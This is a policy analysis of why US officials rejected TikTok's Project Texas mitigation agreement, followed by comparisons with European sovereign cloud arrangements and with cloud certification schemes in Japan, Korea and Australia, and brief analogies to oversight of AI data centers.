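On 23 August 2022, TikTok sent the American government the final draft of a national security agreement, the formal version of Project Texas. A subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) would run the American app, and Oracle would host and inspect it. The two sides had exchanged scores of drafts over two years. On 6 March 2023, officials told the company that the plan was not enough and that ByteDance would have to sell TikTok's American operations.

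David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, later explained in a sworn declaration why Washington rejected Project Texas. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* contains the public version, with classified passages blacked out, and replies from two experts who testified for TikTok: Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, and Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley. Neither saw the classified passages, so they could not answer the government's whole case.

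### No view into China

Chinese law can require a company to help the state's intelligence services and to keep the request secret. Newman objected that neither American officials nor Oracle would see ByteDance's dealings with the Chinese government. They might watch data leave Oracle's servers, but they could not tell whether an engineer needed the transfer or an intelligence officer had requested it.

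Simkins accepted for the sake of argument that the threat was high, but replied that a secret order from Beijing could do harm only if ByteDance had a way to carry it out, and that the agreement closed off those ways. Officials would also see more of how TikTok worked than they could at any other major social network. His argument is good for anything the agreement prohibited, but weaker for the access ByteDance would legitimately keep.

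### Monitoring and deterrence

As an example of an enforceable agreement, Newman imagined one for a Chinese-owned business next to a military base. CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the building, put a guard at the entrance and check the visitor log against camera footage. He saw no similarly clear line between permitted and forbidden activities at TikTok, because the two would look the same from outside. Officials could not deter breaches they could not detect, and Newman doubted that agents of the Chinese state would fear American fines or prosecution anyway.

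The government also said it lacked the staff to monitor the agreement. An FBI official said the bureau had no agents or analysts dedicated to monitoring such agreements. Simkins pointed out that the draft gave most of this work to Oracle and other outside firms, which TikTok would pay. Anyone who learned of a possible violation would have one day to report it. CFIUS often relies on outside monitors, so this arrangement largely answers the complaint about staff. But more auditors would do little to detect a conversation in Beijing that left no trace in TikTok's systems.

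### The subsidiary's independence

USDS would still belong to TikTok, and ByteDance expected the two to meet often. Newman predicted that USDS staff would not resist pressure from the Chinese government. He cited a December 2022 Forbes report, published seven months after TikTok created USDS, that ByteDance had fired four employees for improperly tracking journalists' IP addresses. People who knew TikTok's operations had also told investigators that its staff sent restricted American user data through Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which left the data on servers in China.

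Simkins replied that the draft was stricter than the usual arrangement for American defence contractors, because every USDS director would be a security director with a duty to the American government. He said that regular meetings with a parent company are normal under such agreements, and that the incidents Newman described happened when no signed agreement was in force. He is right that the incidents do not show the agreement would have failed, but they gave officials a reason to doubt that ByteDance would comply with it.

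### Data that would still reach ByteDance

The draft protected most personal data but let some categories go to ByteDance. Newman said these included engineering data, business metrics and e-commerce data, and called the exceptions a large loophole. Users could also agree to share more data. He doubted that anonymisation would work, citing a 2019 study that found 15 demographic facts would identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

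According to Simkins, the exceptions were narrow and needed the government's consent, and even anonymised user data would stay protected. To route traffic, TikTok could send identifiers such as phone numbers only after hashing them, turning them into values that are extremely hard to reverse without a key. Weber added that some of the government's examples of re-identification relied on precise GPS data, which the current American app did not collect.

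Simkins also denied that any user could opt in to sharing more. But the exceptions listed in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in TikTok's lawsuit, include data that users authorised TikTok to share, which seems to support Newman. The experts showed that the data flow would be smaller and better controlled than Newman suggested, but they did not show that it would stop.

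### Two billion lines of code

ByteDance told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines. Windows has about 50 million, by Newman's count. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if nobody changed it, but ByteDance changed it regularly.

Simkins called the comparison misleading because the 2 billion lines included the software on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Reviewers would scan the code automatically, compare open-source components with the public versions and read only selected parts by hand. The draft gave Oracle 180 days for the first review, after which Oracle could concentrate on changes. Weber objected that Newman was asking for a "perfect review", which no software company could pass.

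The experts have the better argument about size, since the UK's Huawei centre found many flaws with a small staff. But Oracle, like that centre, could not have ruled out a deliberate weakness hidden among accidental ones, and TikTok's code changed constantly.

### The temporary stop

Newman described the government's power to suspend the app, which TikTok advertised as a "kill switch", as limited to listed violations. Most of these were obvious, such as refusing to let Oracle inspect the code or failing to pay it. Officials could not suspend the app just because intelligence agencies had become worried about the algorithm, and TikTok could go to court at each step.

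Simkins replied that the list included running unreviewed code and breaking the access controls on protected data. The government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, and the stop would take effect within three days. Oracle could also suspend the service if it found a problem in the code. Simkins knew of no CFIUS agreement with such a strong unilateral remedy. Both descriptions can be true, because the stop was a powerful remedy for breaches of the agreement but no use against harm that didn't breach it.

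### Influence through ordinary features

TikTok's staff can manually promote a video so that more people see it, a practice called "heating". Viewers are not told which videos have been heated. The company uses heating for commercial reasons, but Newman warned that China could use it to spread messages it liked. If a hostile power invaded an American ally, videos attacking the alliance might suddenly become common on TikTok. They might be popular, an editor might have considered them newsworthy, or Beijing might have asked for them. The code would be identical in all three cases, so even a flawless review of it would not show which explanation was correct.

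Simkins answered that the agreement did not rely on code review for promoted posts. USDS would have to approve each promotion campaign, and each would have its own identification number. Oracle and a third-party monitor would compare the records with TikTok's published policies. Weber noted that other platforms also promote posts, and that the abuses Forbes had reported involved employees boosting their own accounts or those of people they knew.

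These controls would probably catch a crude campaign. They would be less effective against a series of choices that each had a plausible commercial explanation, because a record of who promoted a video does not prove why they did it. An inspector at an AI data center could have a similar problem, since the same approved software can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

The government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's request, and the D.C. Circuit found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied this.

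### An agreement that rested on trust

Newman argued that every mitigation agreement needs some trust, because the company controls the sensitive data from day to day. The Defense Department can usually trust a foreign-owned contractor to follow its rules because breaking them could cost the contractor profitable contracts. A hostile government might care more about intelligence than profit, and could order a company to act against its own commercial interests. Officials could not check enough of what ByteDance did, and they were unwilling to trust it for the rest.

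Simkins replied that the government had used similar board arrangements in scores of cases where it had negative intelligence about the foreign parent. He also asked why officials could not trust Oracle, which would carry out the most important measures. Weber observed that outside monitors exist to make up for a lack of trust, and that the government had accepted them even for Chinese companies that had committed crimes.

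But a monitor can replace trust only in matters it can observe. The dispute is therefore still about the secret requests and ambiguous editorial choices that worried Newman from the start. His case is strongest on those, and weaker where he treats the size of the code or the shortage of government staff as decisive.

### The 2024 law and the courts

Congress settled the matter with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The Act barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. It also lets the president apply the same rule to other apps controlled by China or three other countries, after public notice and a report to Congress.

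TikTok argued that its draft agreement would have protected the country with less damage to free speech. On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the law. The judges accepted that the draft would have reduced the risks to some extent. But they treated the disagreements over Oracle, USDS and the temporary stop as matters of judgment rather than fact, and deferred to the government's judgment on national security. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether Project Texas would have worked.

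The court also worried that the agreement's power to shut down a major communications platform would involve the government in the platform's daily operations and "raise its own set of First Amendment questions". The judges compared this power to a law the Supreme Court struck down in 1965, which had postal officials screen communist propaganda sent to Americans from abroad. A forced sale, by contrast, leaves the new owner free to show the same videos. Officials had complained that the shutdown power was too narrow, but a broader one would have made the constitutional problem worse. A host state that wanted the power to switch off a public chatbot might face a similar objection in its own courts.

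In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one the D.C. Circuit had assumed.

### The joint venture

President Trump delayed enforcing the ban while his administration arranged a sale. On 22 January 2026, a new company took charge of content moderation, app security and American users' data. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* gives the main terms. Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, each own 15 percent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control.

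Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold another 30.1 percent, according to a memo that Fortune (2025) reported the month before. If the final shares matched the memo, ByteDance and those affiliates together own half of the venture.

The venture's seven directors include TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, and executives from Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX. An independent director chairs the security committee, and the MGX executive sits on it. The venture grew out of the old USDS unit, where its chief executive and security chief both worked.

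| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's stake | All of USDS, through TikTok | 19.9 percent |
| Board | Three government-approved directors with no ties to ByteDance | Seven directors, including TikTok's chief executive |
| User data | In Oracle's American cloud, with exceptions | In Oracle's American cloud |
| Algorithm | USDS trains it in Oracle's cloud, using ByteDance's code | The venture retrains it on American data in Oracle's cloud |
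| Code review | Oracle, with a separate inspector checking the process | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Government power to stop the app | For listed violations | None announced |

TikTok's global business keeps a minority stake, and its American companies still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing. They also make sure the American app works with the rest of TikTok.

### Whether the new arrangement is different

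In August 2026 the White House ended the ban on TikTok on federal devices because it judged that the move to American investors had removed the security threat, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). Critics see much less change. Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, point out that ByteDance still has a large stake and that Americans kept using the same app. They also argue that the law behind the device ban still covers TikTok. NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized* notes that TikTok was already storing American data with Oracle before the deal.

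The technical safeguards closely resemble the ones Newman rejected. On paper, some of the checks are weaker, because the draft agreement would have kept TikTok's executives off the USDS board, and Oracle now helps review the code of a business it partly owns. The main difference is who controls the company. Most of the owners now have commercial reasons to obey American law and no obligation to obey Beijing, which addresses much of Newman's objection about trust. His worries about the code would remain if ByteDance's engineers in China still write it, and the venture's announcement does not make clear whether they do.

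Little is publicly known about how the venture works in practice. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the venture's security chief, Will Farrell, would appear before a House committee on 15 September, where members could ask about Chinese involvement. The company had pulled out of an earlier appearance by Farrell in August, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). TikTok's representatives are due at a public round table on 15 December 2026 to answer questions about how American users' data is protected and whether China might influence the algorithm.

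## European sovereign clouds: local operators and joint ventures for American technology

Project Texas would have placed an American company, Oracle, between a Chinese-owned app and its American users. Some of Europe's sovereign clouds use a similar arrangement for American technology, with Google or Microsoft supplying the software and a French or German company running it. Even customers who don't suspect Google or Microsoft of spying may want this, because they worry that the US government could order either company to hand over data or stop its service.

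### Disclosure and disconnection

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. It covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", so moving a server from Virginia to Paris does not protect the data. These demands normally come from criminal investigators. Intelligence agencies can use Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, to compel American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

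On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise's *Not sovereign* reported that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through the body that buys services for schools and town halls. Microsoft repeated its usual assurance that it would challenge an American demand, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*, but it would have to comply if it lost. Carniaux added that no such transfer had ever happened. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what American law could require, but not evidence that anyone had used that law against French public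 bodies.

A government can also order a company to stop serving a customer, usually through sanctions or export controls. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court, but the case made the danger of a cut-off seem less theoretical. CESIN (2026), an association of French security officers, warns that a geopolitical disagreement could lead to a country, a company or even an individual being cut off. The head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), lists technological cut-off and the reach of foreign law among the risks the agency must consider.

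### France's ownership limits

France addresses both risks through SecNumCloud, a security qualification that ANSSI awards to cloud services. The first official version appeared in 2016, according to Scalingo's *Inside SecNumCloud 3.2*. The current version, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), added protection against non-EU law. A provider must have its head office in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of its capital or votes individually and 39 percent collectively.

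The provider can still buy American technology, but the supplier must have no practical way to obtain customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep the service running by itself. Google can therefore write the software for a qualified cloud but cannot operate it. The American law that forced TikTok's sale also relied on an ownership limit.

Companies can sell cloud services in France without the SecNumCloud qualification, so the government's leverage comes from its own purchases. According to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026), an order from the prime minister in August 2026 made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for the state's most sensitive data when private companies host it. France had already sent the European Commission a draft rule with conditions on who holds a provider's capital and voting rights. Government contracts give providers a reason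 to accept SecNumCloud's limits, but a foreign company that does not want those contracts could ignore them. An American developer could do so, for example, if it built a data center in France to serve users elsewhere.

Qualification involves meeting 276 requirements in 15 areas, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026) reports that Free Pro, a French telecom company, spent more than two years on the process before it qualified in December 2026.

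Few providers are qualified so far. There were nine in 2025, according to TelcoTitans' *Chief Trust Officer on Orange Business' 'gold' standard for secure cloud services*. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported that OVHcloud, a large French provider, qualified its public cloud in September 2026, and that Numspot, a smaller company, qualified its basic infrastructure service.

### Who owns, runs and updates the cloud

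Europe's sovereign clouds built on American technology follow three designs. A local company can run the technology under licence, the American company can set up a separate European subsidiary, or the American company can run the service itself with added controls.

| | Local operator | European subsidiary | American company with added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | S3NS (Google), Bleu and Delos (Microsoft) | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud |
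| Owner | European companies, with a minority stake for Google in S3NS | Amazon | Microsoft |
| Operator | The local company | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Microsoft, with European staff controlling access |
| Encryption keys | The operator or the customer | AWS or the customer | The customer |
| Updates | The operator installs them, after its own tests at S3NS | Amazon's staff in the EU | Microsoft |
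| If the American company withdraws | Installed software can keep running, but without new fixes | The cloud can run while disconnected, but Amazon still owns it | Customers depend on Microsoft's promises |

The local operator design gives the strongest protection against a demand for data, because the American company neither holds the data nor controls the company that does. The other two designs still involve an American parent company that a court could order to act.

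### S3NS

Thales, a French defence and technology company, founded S3NS in 2022 and owns most of it. S3NS employs nearly 200 people and runs a separate copy of Google's cloud in France. ANSSI qualified it on 17 December 2025. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the review as covering hundreds of requirements. The qualification covers more than twenty services. Auditors return every year, with a full review every three years.

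Google's updates first go into a quarantine area that holds no customer data. S3NS takes each program apart with automated tools, checks it against a list of security criteria and compares its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install it for customers. It also has access to Google's source code, but about five million system components change every year, so its engineers cannot read most of the changes themselves.

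Unlike the inspectors at the UK's Huawei centre, S3NS can refuse an update, but not indefinitely, because updates also contain security fixes. S3NS makes its money by selling Google's technology, so it has less reason than British officials had to publish bad news about its supplier.

Google hopes to repeat the model. In Germany, it offers the same kind of isolated cloud, run by a local partner, but only as a preview.

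### Bleu and Delos

Bleu offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and 365 office software. Two French companies, the consultancy Capgemini and the phone company Orange, each own half of Bleu, and Microsoft has no stake in it. Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, says in Capgemini's *From policy to platform* that customers can keep using familiar software without retraining their staff. Bleu refuses to serve companies outside the EU, because doing business in the United States might expose it to the American laws it was created to avoid.

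*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu opened fully in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. It is less clear whether Bleu has qualified for SecNumCloud. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* put the expected approval in the first half of 2026. Coumaros calls Bleu's environment ANSSI-certified, but LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance*, published in October 2026, still referred to Bleu as a future trusted cloud.

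Bleu's customers include the power company EDF, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the bank Crédit Mutuel, none of which uses it for everything. According to Converge Digest, Orange's business division reviewed more than 400 of its applications and began to move 70 percent of its IT to Bleu, but kept its most sensitive work on its own cloud. Bleu had not yet qualified, so Orange may have kept that work because of timing more than doubts about Microsoft's technology.

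Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, was set up to provide Microsoft's cloud to German public bodies in much the same way.

### Amazon's European subsidiary

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It plans to invest more than €7.8 billion there by 2040, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. The cloud is separate from Amazon's others and has its own companies. Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* describes a new parent company and three subsidiaries under German law, whose managers must be EU citizens living in the EU. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reported that staff based in the EU run the cloud and that Amazon plans to move gradually to staffing it only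 with EU citizens.

The cloud also has an advisory board, which AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as independent and legally bound to act in the sovereign cloud's best interest. But Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* names five new members, and three are Amazon employees. One of these three is a public policy executive whose team, according to AWS, promotes cloud computing and AI to policymakers. Unlike the security directors of an American defence contractor, the board's members are not subject to government approval. The board may give useful advice, but it would be a weak defence against an order from Amazon's headquarters.

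The legal protection is also uncertain. Amazon ultimately owns the German companies, so an American court might decide that Amazon controls their data. The German managers could reply that European law forbids them to hand it over, and Amazon could argue that its systems prevent its staff from reading customers' data. The strength of these defences will remain unknown until a court rules on them.

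Amazon has a better answer to the fear of disconnection. It designed its European Sovereign Cloud to keep operating if links to the rest of the world fail, according to ADMIN Magazine's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Now Generally Available* (2026). Amazon has also promised selected staff in Europe access to a copy of the source code so that they could maintain the service in an emergency. This would help in a technical failure or a sudden American ban, but it would help less if Amazon itself decided to leave.

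### Customer-held keys

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud changes less about who is in charge. Microsoft runs it, keeps the data in Europe, gives European staff control over access and lets customers control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Eviden (2026), part of the French technology group Atos, announced in November that customers could manage their Azure encryption keys on its equipment, outside Microsoft's systems.

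Suppose a hospital in Lyon stores its patient records with Microsoft but keeps the encryption key on a machine in its own basement. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over the files, Microsoft could supply only scrambled data. But when a doctor opens a record, the cloud usually has to decrypt it to work on it, and someone with enough control over Microsoft's servers might be able to copy it then. Special chips can make this much harder, but the hospital still has to trust the company that runs them. If Microsoft had to shut down the service, the hospital could still unlock its records but would have nowhere to run its software.

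Microsoft has promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services. In April 2025 it also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost the case. These are serious promises, but the partners would have to take over a huge system at short notice, whereas S3NS already operates one.

### One standard for 27 countries

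A qualification that only France recognises is of limited use to a provider that wants to sell across Europe. In 2019 the EU began work on a common cloud certification scheme, EUCS. France wanted its highest level to require protection from non-EU law, as SecNumCloud does. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that this would shut out American providers, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. Coumaros complains that a provider still needs a separate certification in every country. He expects the final scheme to cover cybersecurity but perhaps not ownership or foreign law. Bleu would benefit from strict ownership rules, but he is right that a purely technical standard cannot stop a lawful American demand.

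The European Commission tried a more flexible method in October 2025, when it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender worth up to €180 million. The framework rates services from level 0 to level 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal exposure, supply chain and technology. Abilian, a French open-source software company, used it to assess Bleu in 2026. It gave Bleu the top level for EU jurisdiction but only level 2 for exposure to foreign law, partly because Bleu had not yet qualified for SecNumCloud. Buyers can learn more from these ratings than from a pass or fail. A host state could grade an AI site separately on its ownership, security and ability to run without its parent company.

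On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Parliament and the member states had not finished considering it by 18 November, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

Critics disagree about what the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would do. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that the US CLOUD Act would prevent any American provider from legally meeting its standards. The technology industry's trade group calls the proposal discriminatory (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). But Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve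 the status quo. One reason is that its test of whether an activity contributes to "the preservation of public order" would exclude some public-sector work.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the strictest level could exclude American companies but apply to too few contracts to affect them much. Coumaros puts the American hyperscalers' share of the European cloud market at around 70 percent, and most of their customers are not buying cloud services to store state secrets.

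### Custody without a say in development

The local operators offer real custody of data. They decide who can enter the building, who can log in and what leaves the network, and American law has no obvious way to reach them directly. They probably also offer some continuity of service. If Google stopped cooperating, S3NS would still have its servers, its staff and a working copy of the software, but it would have to find and fix new security flaws in code it did not write. It could probably manage this for a few months. Over several years the work would become much harder, and S3NS would also need replacement hardware.

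None of the designs gives a European government a say in how the technology develops. Google decides which features to build, which services to drop and how the next version will work. S3NS can inspect and reject an update, but it cannot require Google to write a different one. The French state is further removed, because ANSSI sets requirements for the operator and checks compliance mainly through audits. This arrangement is reasonable for keeping tax records away from a foreign court, but it would be a poor one for a government worried about what the technology might do.

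Coumaros regards complete independence as impossible, since even European-owned clouds use American or Asian hardware and software. He would settle for an acceptable level of dependence. That may well be sensible for email and databases, because a year-old version can still be useful. AI models become outdated much faster, so a country that kept an old model after a cut-off would soon fall behind.

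### Frontier models and training capacity

Neither S3NS nor Bleu is known to offer the most capable American AI models, or enough chips to train one. When S3NS qualified, Thales said managed AI services were still to come. In March 2026 Patience listed only the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, in S3NS's plans for the following 18 months. Snowflake, an American data company, announced in October 2026 that it intended to host its platform and AI service on Bleu.

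Part of the difficulty is technical, because SecNumCloud requires an operator to know and control everything that enters or leaves its cloud. Coumaros explains that a language model would therefore have to run on Bleu's own servers, and Bleu would have to be certain that customers' use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was not training a model outside Europe.

American companies offer AI more readily in the cloud designs they control. Amazon planned to include Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in its European cloud, though using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French developer Mistral announced "sovereign" AI that could run disconnected from the internet. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, reports that it did not meet the French definition of "sovereign". Microsoft also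 added AI to the version of Azure that customers run on their own premises. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, concludes that this helps customers keep operating but leaves them exposed to American law.

Frontier developers may have a stronger reason to refuse a local operator. To run a model independently, a company like S3NS would need a copy of the model's weights, which thieves might steal. The developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved machines, but it could then stop the model by withholding the key. Sovereign cloud customers want to hold the key because the data is theirs, whereas the developer would want to hold the key to the weights at the 300-megawatt site in the earlier example. Local hospitals that used the model would then depend on the developer to keep releasing the key.

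## Certification before market entry: cloud and data center schemes in Japan, Korea, Australia and the UK

Several middle powers outside Europe run certification schemes like France's SecNumCloud. The government publishes its requirements for cloud services, any company can apply, and an assessor checks whether the company meets them. The government then adds services that pass to a list from which public bodies can buy. CFIUS and Team Telecom instead negotiate with one company at a time about one deal or licence.

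Certification costs less per company because officials write the requirements once, and companies can read them before they design anything. It also treats foreign and domestic companies alike, at least formally. An American company has less reason to complain about an assessment if its Japanese or Australian rivals go through the same one.

But general requirements may miss a risk specific to one company. Suppose two companies apply to host a country's tax records, and both encrypt the data and vet their staff as the rules require. One of them has borrowed heavily from a foreign state's investment fund, which can take over the company if it misses a payment. Officials negotiating a mitigation agreement could ask for a term about the loan, but an assessor whose checklist does not cover loans would have to pass both companies.

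| | Japan: ISMAP | Korea: CSAP | Australia: Hosting Certification Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2020 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Assessor | An approved private audit firm | A state internet security agency, plus a check by the intelligence service | The Department of Home Affairs or a team it authorises |
| Levels | A standard track and a lighter one for low-risk services | High, middle and low | Strategic and Assured |
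| Renewal | About every year | Every five years | Reviewed every year |
| Number certified | 77 services (June 2025) | 114 certificates (September 2024) | 16 cloud services, plus sites of 13 data center companies |

Japan's total comes from *ISMAP Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), Korea's from the law firm Hwawoo's *클라우드컴퓨팅서비스보안인증제도(CSAP)*, and Australia's from the Department of Home Affairs' *Certified Service Providers*.

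### Japan asks for disclosure

Four Japanese government bodies jointly own ISMAP, the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program, and a public technology agency runs it day to day. An audit firm checks a cloud provider's security, and the provider then applies to have its service added to the ISMAP list. According to Microsoft's *ISMAP overview*, government agencies can buy a listed service without assessing it themselves, so one audit can replace dozens of separate agency assessments.

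ISMAP puts few limits on foreign companies. TIMEWELL, a Japanese technology company, searched all 45 pages of the ISMAP control standard and found no duty to keep data in Japan. Providers have to tell customers in which countries their data may be stored, and assess the risk that foreign law could apply to it. France's SecNumCloud addresses the same risk by limiting foreign ownership of providers. Japan's approach is much easier for an American company to accept, but each agency has to decide whether the disclosed risk is too high.

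### Korea's separation rule

Korean law requires public bodies to give priority to cloud services certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP). The Korea Internet and Security Agency awards the certificate, but a company must also pass a security assessment by the National Intelligence Service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

For years Korea's CSAP rules required a public body's data to be on equipment not shared with private customers, known as physical separation. This kept out foreign companies that ran their services on shared systems. In 2023 the government divided CSAP into three tiers and allowed logical separation at the lowest one, according to Jungwon Yoon of *Asia Business Daily*. Under logical separation, a city library's website could share a server with a video game, and software would keep the two apart. This is cheaper, but a flaw in the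 software might let one customer reach the other's data.

Microsoft and Google obtained low-tier certificates, and Amazon followed in 2025. According to AWS, Amazon's certificate covers its data center region in Seoul and a smaller network site there. The certificates have won the American companies only a limited share of public work. In June 2026 the Korean government's purchasing system listed six infrastructure services based on Amazon's cloud, four on Microsoft's and four on Google's (한, 2026, *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장…보안 개편 영향은*). Korean partners such as LG CNS sell many of these services. Naver, NHN and KT, which hold middle-tier certificates, still lead the market.

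The US Trade Representative has repeatedly pressed Korea to relax its cloud rules. In February 2026 BSA, an American software industry group, warned in *Korea* (2026) that making CSAP "voluntary" would change little if public bodies still had to follow the old requirements. It asked Korea to drop unnecessary rules on data location and to recognise international certificates.

Korea announced a broad reform two months later. From the second half of 2027, a company will need only the intelligence service's verification to sell cloud services to public bodies, according to Digital Today. Existing CSAP certificates will stay valid until they expire. The organisations that assess companies for CSAP will also assess them under the new system, and a committee that includes outside experts will review whether the results are fair, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Unifies Public Cloud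 Verification Process*.

In September the intelligence service circulated draft rules that would help American companies more directly. The draft distinguishes a cloud's data plane, where customers' data is stored and processed, from its control plane, the systems that create servers, manage accounts and set up networks. The data plane would stay in Korea on physically separate equipment, while the control plane could be abroad with only logical separation. The draft would also accept security equipment with international certificates. *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다* (최, 2026) attributes the change to trade friction with the United States and other countries and to growing demand for cloud services as organisations adopt AI.

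Korean cloud companies object that the government required them to pay for separate systems, and that foreign rivals would now avoid the expense. They have a commercial interest in saying so. Their other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that Korean officials might not be able to investigate a fault or break-in that began in a control plane abroad as thoroughly as one at a Korean company (한, 2026, *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나…국내업계 "역차별 없어야"*).

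An AI site would raise the same problem. A frontier developer could run chips in Korea from an office in California, where it might also keep the records of who started each training run. Inspectors could visit every room in the Korean building without learning who started the runs. A host state that allowed this arrangement would need the company to promise to keep copies of those records in the country or to hand them over within a set time.

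### Australia's deed

Australia's Hosting Certification Framework comes closest to a mitigation agreement. Government bodies must use certified services for sensitive data and for systems at the PROTECTED classification level, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Safeguarding Australian Government data*. The framework covers cloud services and the buildings that house them.

Applicants sign a contract called a Deed of Certification. A company certified as Strategic must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control. An Assured company has fewer reporting duties and faces smaller penalties if it makes changes that increase the risk to its government customers. Assured certification seems to have attracted little interest, since every service on the current list is Strategic. The department expected most government bodies to want Strategic certification, which gave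 companies little reason to apply for Assured certification.

Australia's requirements cover ownership, staff and suppliers as well as computer security. The Department of Home Affairs' *Service Providers* requires applicants to show that "low-risk entities" own most of the company and that the people who control it will make decisions consistent with Australia's interests. Staff with access to secure areas or government data need suitable clearances. Applicants must explain who supplies water, gas and backup power, who cleans the building, and how they control support staff who log in from abroad. A cloud company can use only data centers that officials have certified or fully assessed.

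Companies certified under Australia's hosting scheme must also file a declaration every year and regular lists of their government contracts, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps*. They must report upcoming changes that could harm the government, including changes in ownership, management, subcontractors or strategic direction. CFIUS negotiates similar duties with individual foreign owners, while Australia imposes them on local companies too.

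### Amazon's route onto the list

Amazon Web Services already had a large business with the Australian government when the framework began. *A cloud hangs over Amazon data certification*, by Brookes, reports that the company's A$39 million contract from 2019 had grown to more than A$283 million by late 2021. Industry sources told Brookes that Amazon hesitated to join at first.

Under the current procedure, a company registers its interest and receives a pack containing the deed, a declaration, a non-disclosure agreement and the security objectives it must meet. It signs and returns the documents. Officials then collect evidence through paperwork, site inspections and workshops, which takes three to six months on average. If the company passes, it receives a certificate and an identification number for each service, which it quotes when it bids for contracts.

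Amazon and three Australian companies were the first cloud companies to obtain Strategic certification, in late 2021. Under the deed, a Strategic company that broke the agreement had to pay the government's reasonable costs of moving to another provider. This was a serious commitment for Amazon, which had many government customers. Departments that had recently left a Sydney data center belonging to the Chinese-owned company Global Switch had reportedly spent about A$500 million on the move.

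Amazon itself used that Global Switch site. Amazon would not tell Brookes how far it complied with the framework, or whether its certification depended on promises to fix problems later. The agency then in charge also refused to publish such promises. Vault Cloud, one of the Australian companies, voluntarily disclosed two, which required it to obtain a further security certification and to get clearances for its board members and some managers.

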